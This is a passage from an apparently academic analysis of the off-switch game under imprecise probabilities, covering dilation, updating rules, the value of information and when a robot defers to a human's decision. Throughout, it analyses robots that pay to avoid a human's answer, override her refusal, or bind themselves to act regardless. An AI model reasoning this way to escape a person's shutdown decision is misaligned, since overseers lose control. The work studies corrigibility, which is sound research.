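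The same condition applies if $p$ is itself ambiguous, as long as any value of $p$ can occur with any error rate and $p$ is never exactly 0 or 1. With the two conflicting reports of 0.4 and 0.9 and an error rate between 0.05 and 0.35, approval changes the range to 0.55–0.99 and rejection to 0.03–0.83. Rejection makes the range much wider, but it also lowers its upper bound, so this isn't dilation.

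If Alice's error rates differ between good and bad plans, an overall error rate below one half isn't enough to prevent dilation. Her approval is evidence for a plan only if she is more likely to approve good plans than bad ones. Suppose she approves 90% of good plans and somewhere between 85% and 95% of bad ones. If a plan is good with probability $p = 0.6$, she is wrong only 40% to 44% of the time, but the robot can't tell whether she approves good plans more often than bad ones. The robot's probability that the plan is good goes from 0.6 to a range of 0.59–0.61 if she approves it and 0.50–0.75 if she rejects it. A designer should therefore measure her error rates on good and bad plans separately.

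Few people are wrong more often than a coin across all the decisions they make. Approval can still count against a plan in particular situations:

- The message may get reversed. A "yes" to "Shall I cancel the booking?" means the opposite of a "yes" to "Shall I keep the booking?", and the robot may not know which question Alice saw.
- Someone else may be answering. If an intruder has taken over Alice's account, the plans that get approved may be the ones that harm her.
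- Bad plans may look better than good ones. A fraudulent hotel listing can have nicer photographs and a lower price than an honest one, so Alice is more likely to approve it.
- Her decision may depend on a fact whose significance she doesn't know. In the file-deletion game of Garber and colleagues, the human's best policy was always right for modern code and always wrong for legacy code. A robot that didn't know which code it had, and had no probability for it, would be in the same position as the observer of Walley's coins: it would start at 0.5 and end with the full range from 0 to 1 after either answer.

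Dilation can also be too slight to matter. If the upper limit of Alice's error rate rises from 0.35 to 0.51 and the lower limit stays at 0.05, dilation occurs, but approval gives a probability range of 0.59–0.97 and rejection gives 0.07–0.61, so her answer still makes a large difference. Dilation does the most harm when the possible error rates extend about equally far on both sides of one half, such as from 0.3 to 0.7. In that case, either answer would lower a maxmin robot's value for acting from 2 to about −2.2, which gives it a reason to avoid asking.

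### Whether dilation discredits credal sets

Roger White argued in 2010 that dilation shows something wrong with imprecise probabilities. In his puzzle, White knows whether a certain sentence is true, and you have no idea. He takes a fair coin, writes the sentence on one side and its negation on the other, with whichever is true on the heads side, and paints over the coin so that you can't tell heads from tails. He tosses it and the sentence lands face up. Before the toss, your probability for heads was 1/2. Now you know the coin landed heads if and only if the sentence is true, so your probability for heads could be anything from 0 to 1. The same would have happened if the negation had landed face up.

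White found this absurd because a sentence you know nothing about seems irrelevant to how a fair coin landed. He also argued that it violates Bas van Fraassen's *Reflection Principle*, under which your present probability should match the probability you expect to have later. If you know that you will soon have the range from 0 to 1 whatever you see, then by this principle you should already have that range rather than 1/2.

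James Joyce replied by treating the credal set as a committee whose members each have a definite opinion. When the sentence appears, a member who is confident that it is true has good reason to think that the coin landed heads, and one who is confident that it is false has equally good reason to think tails. The sentence's appearance is irrelevant only for a member who thinks it exactly as likely to be true as false. None of them has reasoned badly, and they now disagree about the coin because they already disagreed about the sentence.

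The reply to the argument from Reflection is that an imprecise belief includes more than its range. Each member's present probability does equal the weighted average of its possible future ones. In the off-switch game with an error rate of 0.3, for example, a member that starts at 0.6 rises to 0.78 if Alice approves, which has a probability of 54%, and falls to 0.39 if she rejects, which has a probability of 46%. The two possible future states are also different sets of distributions, even though they give the same range, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Joyce and, later, Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele therefore argued that imprecise belief should be represented by the set rather than by the range.

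In the off-switch game, the 0.78 after approval comes from the distribution that trusts Alice most, while the 0.78 after rejection comes from the one that trusts her least. If the robot later learns that her error rate is 0.3, its estimate will move to 0.78 if she approved and to 0.39 if she rejected. Her answer carried information, but the robot couldn't use it without knowing more about her. This is a good defense of dilation as an account of belief, but it is less help to a maxmin robot that has to choose immediately, because its choice between acting and switching off depends only on the lower end of the range, which is 0.39 after either answer.

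In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey sides with White. He argues that Joyce's account can lead to inconsistent beliefs when combined with the Reflection Principle, so defenders of the account must either find a compelling reason to reject the principle or accept that the rational probability in White's case is precise.

Others think White's puzzle is a poor guide to intuition. Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum pointed out in 2015 that it involves learning an "if and only if" statement, which has surprising effects even on precise probabilities. From Alice's approval, for example, the robot learns that the plan is good if and only if she is right. Suppose the robot starts with precise probabilities of 0.6 that the plan is good and 0.3 that Alice is right. Ordinary conditioning on her approval moves both to 0.39, so the robot becomes less confident in the plan and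 more confident in Alice, which few people would guess.

Pedersen and Wheeler call dilation *proper* when the model correctly represents what the agent knows about how two things are related, and *improper* when it doesn't. This may be the most useful distinction for a designer. If the designer has good evidence that Alice does better than a coin toss, but the robot's set includes error rates up to 0.7, the dilation is improper and the remedy is to correct the set. If she might be answering a reversed question, the dilation is proper. The robot is then right not to treat her approval as support for the plan, and it needs to find out what she was asked.

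The dispute also gives a reason not to treat the width of a range as a measure of the evidence behind it. In White's puzzle, the initial 1/2 comes from the symmetry of the coin, not from many observations. A robot with a precise probability may likewise move to a very wide range after a single answer from the human.

### Other ways to update

Instead of conditioning every distribution, the agent can use *maximum-likelihood* updating, which keeps only the distributions that gave the observed answer its highest probability and conditions those. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this rule an axiomatic basis in 1993. It usually prevents the range from widening, but it has a strange effect on the robot.

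When $p$ is 0.6, most plans are good, so Alice is most likely to approve if her error rate is as low as possible and most likely to reject if it is as high as possible. With error rates from 0.3 to 0.7, the robot therefore assumes 0.3 if she approves and 0.7 if she rejects. Its probability that the plan is good rises to 0.78 either way, because it treats her approval as a competent endorsement and her rejection as a mistake by someone who is usually wrong. A robot that started at 0.4 would fall to 0.22 after either answer. Maximum-likelihood updating can thus make the robot more confident in the view it already favored, whatever Alice answers.

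A simple alternative is to ignore the answer. Grünwald and Halpern (2004), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, give the example of a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighborhoods, but the doctor has no idea which, and many doctors would disregard the address. Grünwald and Halpern prove that if an agent knows the probability of an event but nothing about how an observation relates to it, ignoring the observation gives the best guaranteed expected result. Suppose the probability of tuberculosis is 1/3. A doctor who ignores the address and always predicts flu is wrong a third of the time. A doctor who conditions on the address ends up with the full range from 0 to 1 for the probability of tuberculosis, and the maxmin response is to toss a coin, which is wrong half the time.

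The table compares these rules with a robot that uses the midpoint of the error rates as its single estimate. In every case $p$ starts at 0.6.

| Updating rule | Approval, $e$ from 0.3 to 0.7 | Rejection, $e$ from 0.3 to 0.7 | Approval, $e$ from 0.05 to 0.35 | Rejection, $e$ from 0.05 to 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition every distribution | 0.39–0.78 | 0.39–0.78 | 0.74–0.97 | 0.07–0.45 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
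| Ignore the answer | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Use the midpoint | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.27 |

Ignoring Alice seems sensible when her error rate could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, but it wastes good evidence when the rate is at most 0.35. Always ignoring her would also defeat the purpose of consulting her.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern explain when a maxmin agent should condition. They treat the agent as playing against a bookie, who picks the distribution from the set that is worst for the agent. If the bookie can wait for the answer before picking, conditioning is the best strategy. If the bookie has to pick first, conditioning isn't always best, and ignoring the answer sometimes is. In the off-switch game, a bookie who waited would pick an error rate of 0.7 after an approval and 0.3 after a rejection, which would give the plan only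 a 39% chance of being good in either case. No fixed error rate gives 39% after both answers, so a maxmin robot that conditions and then prepares for the worst is acting as if Alice's reliability could depend on which answer she gave. That might be true of an intruder, but it's an odd assumption about a person whose error rate is unknown but stable.

Grünwald and Halpern also ask which rules are *calibrated*, as a weather forecaster is if it rains on about 10% of the days for which she gives a 10% chance of rain. They prove that only one family of rules is guaranteed to be calibrated. An agent using such a rule conditions either on the exact answer or on a broader event that includes it, such as "Alice gave some answer", which means ignoring what she said. Maximum likelihood fails this test. If 60% of the robot's plans are good but it assigns probability 0.78 to a plan being good whatever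 Alice answers, it will be overconfident in the long run. However, Grünwald and Halpern also show that no rule in the calibrated family achieves the best worst case in the Monty Hall problem.

Economists have proposed other ways to deal with dilation. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer designed *proxy updating* to rule out cases in which all news is bad news, but they defined it only for a restricted class of credal sets. Shishkin and Ortoleva show that a set with a known 50:50 chance and a message of unknown reliability falls outside this class, and the same argument excludes the robot's set with $p = 0.6$. Under Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff's *dynamically consistent* updating, the agent chooses the best plan covering every possible answer in advance and then keeps to it. The drawback is that its choice after an approval can depend on what would have happened after a rejection.

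A compromise between conditioning and maximum likelihood would suit a robot that can test Alice. The robot could keep every error rate that makes her record at least a tenth as probable as the best-fitting rate does. With rates from 0.3 to 0.7, a single answer about a new plan would then rule out nothing, so the robot wouldn't explain away her rejection as a maximum-likelihood robot does. But seven correct judgments in a row on plans of known worth would rule out every error rate of one half or more, and her answers would no longer cause dilation. The cutoff of one tenth is arbitrary, and with a higher one the robot would need less evidence before it trusted her.

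### What people do with ambiguous messages

Shishkin and Ortoleva tested whether dilation affects people's choices. In February 2019, 91 Princeton undergraduates chose a color and said how much a bet on it was worth to them. The bet paid $20 if a ball of that color was drawn from an urn with 50 balls of each color. In another question, they received a message about the ball's color before valuing the bet. The message was correct if a chip drawn from a bag was one color and wrong if it was the other. The proportion of the two colors in the bag was unknown. The message could therefore be evidence for or against the color it named, like Alice's answer when her error rate could be above or below one half.

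The researchers also asked about a bet on an urn of unknown composition and classified the subjects by comparing its value with that of the 50:50 bet. After they excluded two people who gave nonsensical answers to several questions, 35 were averse to ambiguity, 37 were neutral and 17 liked it. The median ambiguity-averse subject valued the unknown urn at $2.50 less than the known one. A maxmin agent with linear utility would show this gap if its probabilities for the unknown urn ran from 0.375 to 0.625. If it had the same range for the bag of chips and conditioned every distribution, any message would lower its value for the 50:50 bet by the same amount, from $10 to $7.50.

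The median change in valuation among the ambiguity-averse subjects was zero. Of these subjects, 57% didn't change their valuation, 31% lowered it and 11% raised it. When Shishkin and Ortoleva let subjects pay to receive or avoid the message, about half of the ambiguity-averse group gave it no value, while 37% preferred to avoid it. The more ambiguity-averse subjects didn't react more strongly once two outliers were excluded. Of those who liked ambiguity, 59% raised their valuation, as the standard theory implies, though most of them still gave the message no value.

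Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest two explanations. People may use another updating rule, such as the dynamically consistent one, which would leave an ambiguity-averse person's valuation unchanged. They may instead condition in the usual way but ignore a message when they see that it could only make them worse off. Inattention is a less likely explanation, because subjects had to click on the reported color and many reacted to messages in other parts of the experiment. When the bet was on an urn of unknown composition, 34% of the ambiguity-averse subjects raised their valuation after the message and 17% lowered it.

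Other experiments have given mixed results. Wada and Kato (2024), in *An Experiment for Dilation Property in Ambiguity*, had 66 students in Japan value bets on a second draw from an urn of unknown composition, with and without imagining the color of the first. The imagined draw tended to raise valuations more among students who disliked ambiguity more, the opposite of what Wada and Kato had predicted. But this is a weaker test of dilation, because drawing a ball and returning it gives real evidence about the urn's contents. The same answer also entered both measures, so random error in it could produce the pattern. In a second experiment with real draws, they again found no dilation in the valuations, though more students said they felt confused after the second draw than after the first. Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022), in *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, found that reactions were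 related to people's attitudes to ambiguity, but they used different messages, which couldn't reveal dilation.

These experiments on Princeton students cannot show whether a robot's probabilities will dilate, because that depends on how the robot is programmed. They will dilate if its designer makes it condition every distribution in a set that allows error rates both above and below one half. The experiments are more relevant to a robot that is supposed to share its user's attitude to ambiguity. Only a minority of the ambiguity-averse subjects valued a bet less after an ambiguous message, so a robot that always did so would behave unlike most of them, even if it matched their choices with Ellsberg's urns. That group had only 35 people, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

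The experimental design would also work on a language model, whose updating rule nobody has specified. The urn should hold 60 balls of one color and 40 of the other, because maximum likelihood and full Bayesian updating give the same result with a 50:50 urn. Suppose the model was told that between 30% and 70% of the chips in the bag produced false messages. If it had linear utility and followed maxmin, it would value a bet paying $20 on the more common color at $12 before the message. After either message, the value would fall to about $7.80 if the model used full Bayesian updating, which conditions every distribution, rise to about $15.60 if it used maximum likelihood, and stay at $12 if it ignored the message.

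## Deciding whether the robot should ask before it acts

A robot that can foresee how it will react to Alice's answer can work out in advance whether it wants to hear that answer. Some maxmin robots do not want to hear it. This depends on whether, after she answers, the robot must follow her decision, may choose again, or has already settled what it will do.

### Three ways of asking

Under *binding deference*, the robot carries out Alice's decision, as in the original off-switch game. A robot that *chooses afresh* hears her answer, updates its probabilities and applies its decision rule again. A robot with a *fixed plan* decides, before asking, what it will do after each possible answer, and then does it. Choosing afresh is worth exactly as much as following the best fixed plan if the robot assigns a single probability to every event, but their values can differ for a maxmin robot.

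Suppose again that the robot knows $p$ is 0.6 and thinks Alice's error rate $e$ could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Acting at once is worth 2. Binding deference is worth $10(0.6 - e)$, which can be as low as −1. If the robot instead chooses afresh after hearing Alice's answer, its updated $p$ could be as low as 0.39 whichever answer she gives. It then values acting at about −2.2, so it switches itself off and gets 0 in either case.

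A robot that fixes its plan before Alice answers has four options. It can act after either answer, which is worth 2, or switch off after either answer, which is worth 0. It can also do what she says, which is worth −1 if her error rate is 0.7, or do the opposite, which is worth −1 if her error rate is 0.3. The best plan by maxmin is to ask Alice and then act regardless of her answer.

| Arrangement | If she approves | If she refuses | Expected payoff | Chance of carrying out a bad plan |
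|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | – | – | 2 | 40% |
| Binding deference | Act | Off | −1 to 3 | 12% to 28% |
| Ask, then choose afresh | Off | Off | 0 | 0% |
| Ask under the best fixed plan | Act | Act | 2 | 40% |

The robot that chooses afresh would give up any amount less than 2 to avoid hearing from Alice. For example, it would take a hotel deal that was worse by 1.9 if the deal expired before she could reply. The robot with a fixed plan has no reason to avoid her answer, but it would act the same way whatever she said.

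### Why a robot would pay not to know

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, describe two urns that hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but how they are divided between the urns is unknown. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. Before the agent knows which urn the coin selected, the chance of black is one half and the bet is worth 1. Once it knows, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and a maxmin agent declines the bet. An agent that foresees this will pay up to 1 to avoid learning which urn it was. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld published a similar case in 2008.

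The result looks odd if one considers each probability in the credal set separately, because Good's theorem applies to each one. In the off-switch game, the robot does best to ask Alice and obey her if her error rate is 0.3, and to ask her and do the opposite if it is 0.7. In each case the expected value is 3, compared with only 2 for acting immediately, so it seems that the robot should ask.

Bradley and Steele explain where this reasoning goes wrong. Each member wants the answer only because it assumes that it will control what happens next. But the whole committee will decide, and by maxmin it will switch the robot off. Every member values switching off at 0, so they all prefer to act immediately. Bradley and Steele compare the agent to Odysseus, who would most like to stay untied and on board while he hears the Sirens, but has himself tied to the mast because he knows that he would jump.

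Maxmin produces this conflict because it violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. After an approval, the robot prefers switching off to acting. But in advance, it prefers a plan that acts after either answer to a plan that acts only after a refusal, because the first has a lower expectation of 2 and the second has −1. Such reversals underlie Wakker's result that agents who violate independence sometimes refuse free information.

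The robot can prefer to avoid Alice's answer even without dilation in the strict sense. Suppose her error rate is between 0.3 and 0.45. At every rate in that range, her approval is evidence for the plan and her refusal is evidence against it. If the robot asks and then decides after hearing her answer, it will do what she says, but this could be worth as little as 1.5, so it prefers to act at once and get 2.

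| Alice's error rate | Act at once | Binding deference | Ask, then choose afresh | Ask under the best fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.35 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 to 0.45 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

The table gives the lowest expected payoff in each case. In the first row, the robot obeys Alice under every way of asking, and it prefers to ask. When $p$ is 0.6, the change occurs at a highest error rate of 0.4. A maxmin robot also stops accepting binding deference at this point, so in this example a designer needs to check only one of the two arrangements.

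All this assumes that the answer is free, which for Good means that learning it doesn't change the options or their payoffs. If Alice's trip is supposed to be a surprise, asking her spoils it, so even an ordinary expected-utility robot might sensibly not ask. Bradley and Steele consider the view that evidence is never free for an agent that would pay to avoid it. They reject this view because Good's definition seems intuitive to them and applies to a wide range of decision theories.

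### When ignoring Alice is the best plan

Grünwald and Halpern's two games against a bookie correspond to the two ways of choosing. The best fixed plan suits the game in which the bookie picks Alice's error rate before she answers, and choosing afresh suits the game in which the bookie picks it after hearing her answer. In the second game, the answer can hurt the robot because the bookie hears it too and, as Grünwald and Halpern note, may be able to make better use of it.

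They also prove a condition under which no fixed strategy that uses the answer has a greater lower expectation than the best one that ignores it. The condition is that, for every probability of a good plan that the robot considers possible, its set includes a distribution with that probability under which the answer is unrelated to the plan's quality. In the off-switch game, an error rate of one half makes the two unrelated. At that rate, any strategy is worth 2 times the chance that the robot acts, so none can guarantee more than 2, and acting whatever Alice says guarantees 2. The argument also covers randomized strategies.

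So a designer who wants the robot to take account of Alice's answers has to rule out an error rate of one half, but the middle row of the table shows that this is not enough.

In the first game, if the set is convex, the best plan is also what an expected-utility agent would do if it believed one particular distribution in the set. With error rates from 0.3 to 0.7, the planning robot acts as if it were certain that Alice errs half the time, which would make her choice uninformative; with rates from 0.05 to 0.35, it acts as if it were certain that she errs 35% of the time. The distribution that the robot acts as if it believed depends on the payoffs, so it might treat the same person as useless in one decision and informative in another.

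Grünwald and Halpern also show that the conflict between planning and choosing afresh disappears if the set contains every way of combining the robot's possible probabilities after an approval with its possible probabilities after a refusal. The set in the example does not meet this condition, because it contains no distribution under which the plan has a 39% chance of being good after either answer.

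A designer could add the missing distributions, but the robot would then switch itself off. Its starting probability would range from 0.39 to 0.78, even though the figure from its records is 0.6, and it would value acting at −2.2 from the outset. It would no longer mind hearing from Alice, but only because it no longer considered the plan worthwhile.

The robot could instead have a single prior over Alice's reliability. Good's theorem then applies, but Grünwald and Halpern warn that when there are few data, a prior chosen for convenience can lead to worse decisions than ignoring the information. Suppose the robot treats every approval rate for good plans as equally likely, and does the same for bad plans. At first it ignores Alice. Once it has seen her approve two good plans, it would respond to a refusal of the next plan by lowering its probability that the plan is good from 0.6 to about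 0.43, and so would obey her. But someone tossing a coin would approve both good plans a quarter of the time, and obeying a coin is worth 1, compared with 2 for acting.

### What binding deference takes away

Iskandar proves that information never has negative value for a maxmin agent that can still use every *constant policy*, a plan that takes the same action whatever the answer. Before asking, the agent can get the lower expectation of its best action. After asking, it can still take that action with the same lower expectation, because the answer doesn't affect the payoff. Being able to respond to the answer can only add to the plans available.

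Without constant policies, a free signal can have negative value. In Iskandar's example, an agent sees one of two signals and can accept or decline a bet that pays 1 if a hidden fact matches the signal and loses 1 if it doesn't. The signal and the fact always match under one distribution and never match under the other. Declining the bet guarantees 0. But if the agent must accept after one signal and decline after the other, its expected payoff could be −0.5, so the free signal has made it worse off.

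Binding deference removes the constant policies in the same way. The robot has to act after an approval and switch off after a refusal, so it can't do either one regardless of Alice's decision. In the example, this lowers the robot's guaranteed payoff from 2 to −1. The robot would lose from binding deference even without ambiguity, since if it knew her error rate was 0.5, it would value binding deference at 1 and acting at 2. Ambiguity makes the loss larger here because the robot evaluates deference at the worst error rate it considers possible.

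This explains why theorems about the value of information have so little bearing on the off switch. They apply to an agent that is free to ignore what it learns, but an off switch is meant to take that freedom away. Proving that a maxmin robot will always be willing to listen to Alice therefore doesn't show that it will let her stop it.

Having the constant policies available isn't always enough, either. Iskandar calculates a policy's value from the agent's point of view before the answer arrives. A robot that chooses again after hearing the answer could act whatever Alice says, but it knows it won't, because it will prefer to switch off after either answer. Iskandar describes the theorem as the single-decision counterpart of the problem that Bradley and Steele found in sequences of decisions. He considers the condition met in medical research planning, where a health agency can always disregard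 an inconclusive trial, but a robot's designer has to make sure that it is met.

### Rules that permit asking

Bradley and Steele start from three claims that can't all be true: it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, imprecise beliefs can be rational, and every plausible decision rule for imprecise beliefs sometimes allows such payments. They weaken the first claim, arguing that a good rule may permit an agent to avoid free evidence but should never require the agent to do so. Maxmin sometimes requires it, while maximality and E-admissibility never do.

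Proving this for maximality requires defining the value of asking for an agent that cannot predict its own later choice. Each member of the committee assigns asking a value for every combination of choices that the rule might permit after the answers. With error rates from 0.3 to 0.7, maximality permits both acting and switching off after either answer. For the member who puts the rate at 0.3, asking could therefore be worth 3, 2, 0 or −1, depending on which combination the robot ends up choosing. The robot rules out one option in favour of another only if, for every member, the second option's worst possible value is higher than the first's best.

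The proof then applies Good's theorem to one member at a time. The rule permits any action that is at least as good as the alternatives under some member, so it permits each member's best action after each answer. The possible values of asking therefore include the value, under that member, of always taking its best action. By Good's theorem, this is at least the value of not asking. Not asking is therefore not certain to be better under any member, so the rule always permits asking.

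In the example, maximality permits the robot to give up as much as 3 units of value to avoid Alice's answer, more than a maxmin robot would give up. Under the member that sets her error rate at 0.3, asking might lead the robot to do the opposite of what she says, which has a value of −1. Acting at once has the same value after a loss of 3.

Bradley and Steele doubt that any rule can do better. An account of choice with imprecise beliefs has to give up either independence or the requirement that the agent be able to rank all its options. Agents that give up independence, as maxmin does, must sometimes pay to remain ignorant, while those that give up the complete ranking are permitted to pay but not required to. Al-Najjar and Weinstein would rather give up imprecise beliefs, which Bradley and Steele treat as a last resort.

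Maximality always permits the robot to ask when asking is free, but this is of little use to the person holding the off switch unless the robot does ask. A designer can therefore add an instruction to ask whenever asking is free, which will never conflict with maximality. A second instruction could tell the robot to do what Alice says whenever maximality permits both acting and switching off.

With both instructions, the robot in the example obeys Alice. It overrides a refusal only if every distribution still favors acting, which, when $p$ is 0.6, requires every error rate in its set to be above 0.4. A maxmin robot accepts binding deference only if no error rate in its set is above 0.4. If doubt about Alice's judgment puts rates both above and below 0.4 in the set, the maxmin robot bypasses her, but the robot with both instructions still obeys her.

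If the robot used Levi's security test as its tie-breaker after hearing Alice's answer, it would choose the option with the higher lower expectation and switch off regardless of what she said. A robot that obeys whenever it is in doubt will also obey an intruder using Alice's account, as long as it thinks the answer might be hers.

### Keeping to the plan

The maxmin robot's problem would also go away if it could commit to its best fixed plan. In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye develops this idea into the general principle that an agent should prefer more free evidence to less if it is certain to follow whichever available plan looked best in advance. The principle applies to agents with imprecise probabilities and to those that follow Buchak's risk-weighted theory.

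Ye argues that better evidence gives a robot more strategies to choose from. Suppose one reviewer errs 10% of the time and another 20%. A robot that consults the better reviewer can match the worse one's results by following the better reviewer's advice with probability 7/8 and otherwise doing the opposite. It would then carry out 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. A robot that consults only the worse reviewer cannot carry out 90% of good plans and only 10% of bad ones, however it uses her answers. Since the better reviewer adds options without removing any, the robot's best strategy with her is at least as good as its best with the worse reviewer, provided that its standard for judging strategies stays the same.

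The maxmin robot judges plans by a probability of 0.6 before it asks, but afterward it judges acting by a probability of 0.39. Because this standard changes, Ye requires the agent to be *resolute*, which means following the plan that was best by the earlier standard even if the agent's preferences have since changed. Some philosophers and economists, including David Gauthier, Edward McClennen and Mark Machina, have argued that rational agents do this anyway.

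In a related proposal, Das (2023) traced the conflict to agents whose updating violates a weak form of the reflection principle. Roughly, such an agent expects its later opinions not to fit its current ones. The robot that goes from 0.6 to the range 0.39–0.78 whatever Alice says seems to be such an agent. If it judges each choice only by the opinions it holds at that moment, gathering free evidence can be irrational. Das proposes a norm for choices over time that keeps free evidence valuable for such agents. Ye notes that this defends the value of evidence only for agents who follow Das's rule.

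Resoluteness is a poor way to keep Alice in control. A resolute robot asks her willingly because it has already decided to act whatever she says. If she refuses, it goes ahead with a plan that, by its updated probabilities, could have an expected payoff of −2.2. The robot that chooses afresh is less consistent, but if someone makes it ask, it switches off when she refuses. A designer worried about a robot that can't be stopped may therefore see the resolute robot as an example of that problem.

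The robot would also need to be certain that it will stick to its plan. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that rationality can require an agent to refuse free information if it is unsure how it will update. A robot that doubts it will stick to its plan has a similar reason not to ask. It might also look for a way to bind itself to the plan, such as a booking it can't cancel.

When Alice is reliable enough, resoluteness does no harm. With error rates from 0.05 to 0.35, the best fixed plan is to obey her, and a resolute robot will do so. But a robot that chooses afresh will obey her too.

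### Trusting a better-informed self

Agents with imprecise probabilities sometimes pay to avoid evidence. Molinari (2023) argues in *Trust the Evidence* that they still value evidence in the sense that they defer to the opinions they would have if they were better informed.

Molinari calls a bet desirable if its expected payoff is positive under every distribution in the agent's set. An agent has *strong total trust* in an expert if, on the assumption that the expert finds a bet desirable, the agent does too. *Weak total trust* requires only that, on the same assumption, the agent does not find the other side of the bet desirable. Molinari proves that an agent has strong total trust in its own updated opinions if every distribution in its set gives every possibility a positive probability and the agent conditions each distribution on the answer. The proof doesn't depend on a decision rule,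 and the result holds even when the updated opinions are more spread out than the original ones.

The principle has an equivalent version for choices between two options, one of which is the default. A closed box contains whichever option the expert prefers, or the default if the expert has no definite preference. An agent with strong total trust prefers the box to the default whenever the expert might prefer the other option.

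Now let the expert be the robot after it has heard Alice's answer, and let the options be acting and switching off. With error rates from 0.05 to 0.35, the informed robot would definitely prefer acting after an approval and switching off after a refusal. The box then amounts to obeying Alice, which is worth between 2.5 and 5.5 and is better than acting or switching off under every distribution. With rates from 0.3 to 0.7, the informed robot has no definite preference after either answer, so the box always contains the default. Alice's answer then changes nothing, even though the robot trusts its informed self completely.

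With rates from 0.3 to 0.45, how much control she has depends on the robot's default. After an approval, the informed robot definitely prefers to act. After a refusal, its probability ranges from 0.39 to 0.55, so it has no definite preference. A robot that defaults to acting then goes ahead despite her refusal, while one that defaults to switching off obeys her. Molinari's theorem applies equally to both robots, so a designer can't tell which one has been built from a proof that the robot trusts its informed self.

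Molinari acknowledges that his results cover only choices between two options, and that supporters of maxmin may find his notion of desirability inadequate. A maxmin robot doesn't need a default, since it compares lower expectations even where the distributions rank the options differently. He thinks there are independent reasons to reject maxmin.

His principles are more useful for the off switch if the expert is Alice. Suppose her approval counts as a preference for carrying out the plan and her refusal as a preference for switching off. Applied to this one decision, strong total trust means that obeying her is better than either acting or switching off under every distribution in the robot's set. This holds exactly when her error rate is always below both $p$ and $1-p$, the same condition under which the robot defers under all five decision rules. Weak total trust requires only that obeying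 her is at least as good as acting under some distribution, and at least as good as switching off under some distribution, possibly a different one. With $p$ at 0.6 and error rates from 0.3 to 0.7, the robot has weak total trust in Alice but not strong total trust.

A stricter principle would require the robot to adopt the expert's entire set of distributions. Molinari shows that this rules out deferring to a *modest* expert, one who isn't certain of being the expert. In his example, one of three scientists is the most accurate, but each is only 80% confident of being that one. Since people often doubt their own judgment, a principle that lets the robot defer to modest experts seems better suited to Alice.

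### Getting a robot to accept a binding decision

Only binding deference, or a tie-breaker that has the same effect, guarantees that a refusal stops the robot. But this is also the arrangement the maxmin robot in the example has the most incentive to avoid. It would give up as much as 3 to act instead of being bound by Alice's decision, compared with 2 to avoid an answer after which it would have to decide again how to act, and nothing to avoid an answer it already plans to ignore. Hard-coding obedience, as Carey suggested, doesn't remove that incentive.

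Penalizing the robot for bypassing Alice may not work either. If the penalty is more than 2, acting becomes worse than switching off, but binding deference is still worth −1, so the robot shuts itself down without asking. A penalty can produce deference if the robot's doubts about Alice are milder. If it considers error rates only up to 0.45, deferring is worth 1.5, and any penalty above 0.5 is enough.

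Evidence about Alice works in both cases. The standard used earlier rules out any error rate that would give her less than a 5% chance of doing as well as she did. Under that standard, six correct judgments in a row lower the highest remaining error rate to just below 0.4. The robot then prefers binding deference to acting, and it also obeys her whether it chooses afresh or follows its best fixed plan. If it instead conditions on her record without ruling out any rates, its range for her error rate is still 0.3 to 0.7 after six correct judgments, and it still prefers to act without asking.

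## Learning the human's preferences when some options cannot be ranked

So far, Alice has always either wanted the hotel or not wanted it, even when she gave the wrong answer. But she may like one hotel for its comfort and another for its price, and have no overall preference between them. Benavoli and colleagues study off-switch games where this can happen and the robot has to learn what the human wants from her past choices.

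### From past choices to a belief about the plan

The human moves first in their game by sending the robot a message made up of choices between options. The robot uses these choices to estimate how much she values a new plan and how much she values the status quo, which is what she gets if the robot does nothing. It then moves as in the original game, except that the status quo replaces switching off. Economists call this a *signalling game* because one player has private information and the other acts on a message about it.

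In their example, the human is choosing how much butter to put in a risotto, on a scale from 1 to 9. The robot sees only eight comparisons, for example that she prefers 6.5 to 3.5 and 3.5 to 8.5, and can't see how much she would enjoy each amount.

The robot's initial belief is a *Gaussian process*, which *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) defines as a distribution over functions. The robot can draw any number of random curves from it, usually smooth ones, each of which is a guess about her taste. It discards every curve that contradicts one of her comparisons, and the rest make up its new belief. If she sometimes errs, it gives a contradicted curve less weight instead of discarding it. Where she has made few comparisons, the remaining curves still differ, so the robot stays uncertain.

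A simpler case shows how a choice can give the robot information about an option that wasn't offered. Suppose the robot considers all six rankings of hotels A, B and C equally likely, and Alice picks A over B. Three rankings remain (ABC, ACB and CAB), and A beats C in two of them, so the probability that she prefers A to C rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If she then picks B over C, only ABC remains.

Error-free comparisons reveal the order of the human's preferences but not their strength. To calculate expected payoffs, the robot has to infer the strength from its prior or from her mistakes, since people reverse themselves more often when two options are close in value.

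### How much uncertainty the robot needs

The robot's choice depends on three numbers: the expected advantage $m$ of the plan over the status quo, the standard deviation $s$ of the robot's belief about that advantage, and the standard deviation $n$ of the human's error in judging it. The formula that Benavoli and colleagues derive for the value of deferring then simplifies to an incentive of

$$\Delta = \frac{s^2}{t}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{m}{t}\right) - |m|\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{t}\right), \qquad t = \sqrt{s^2 + n^2},$$

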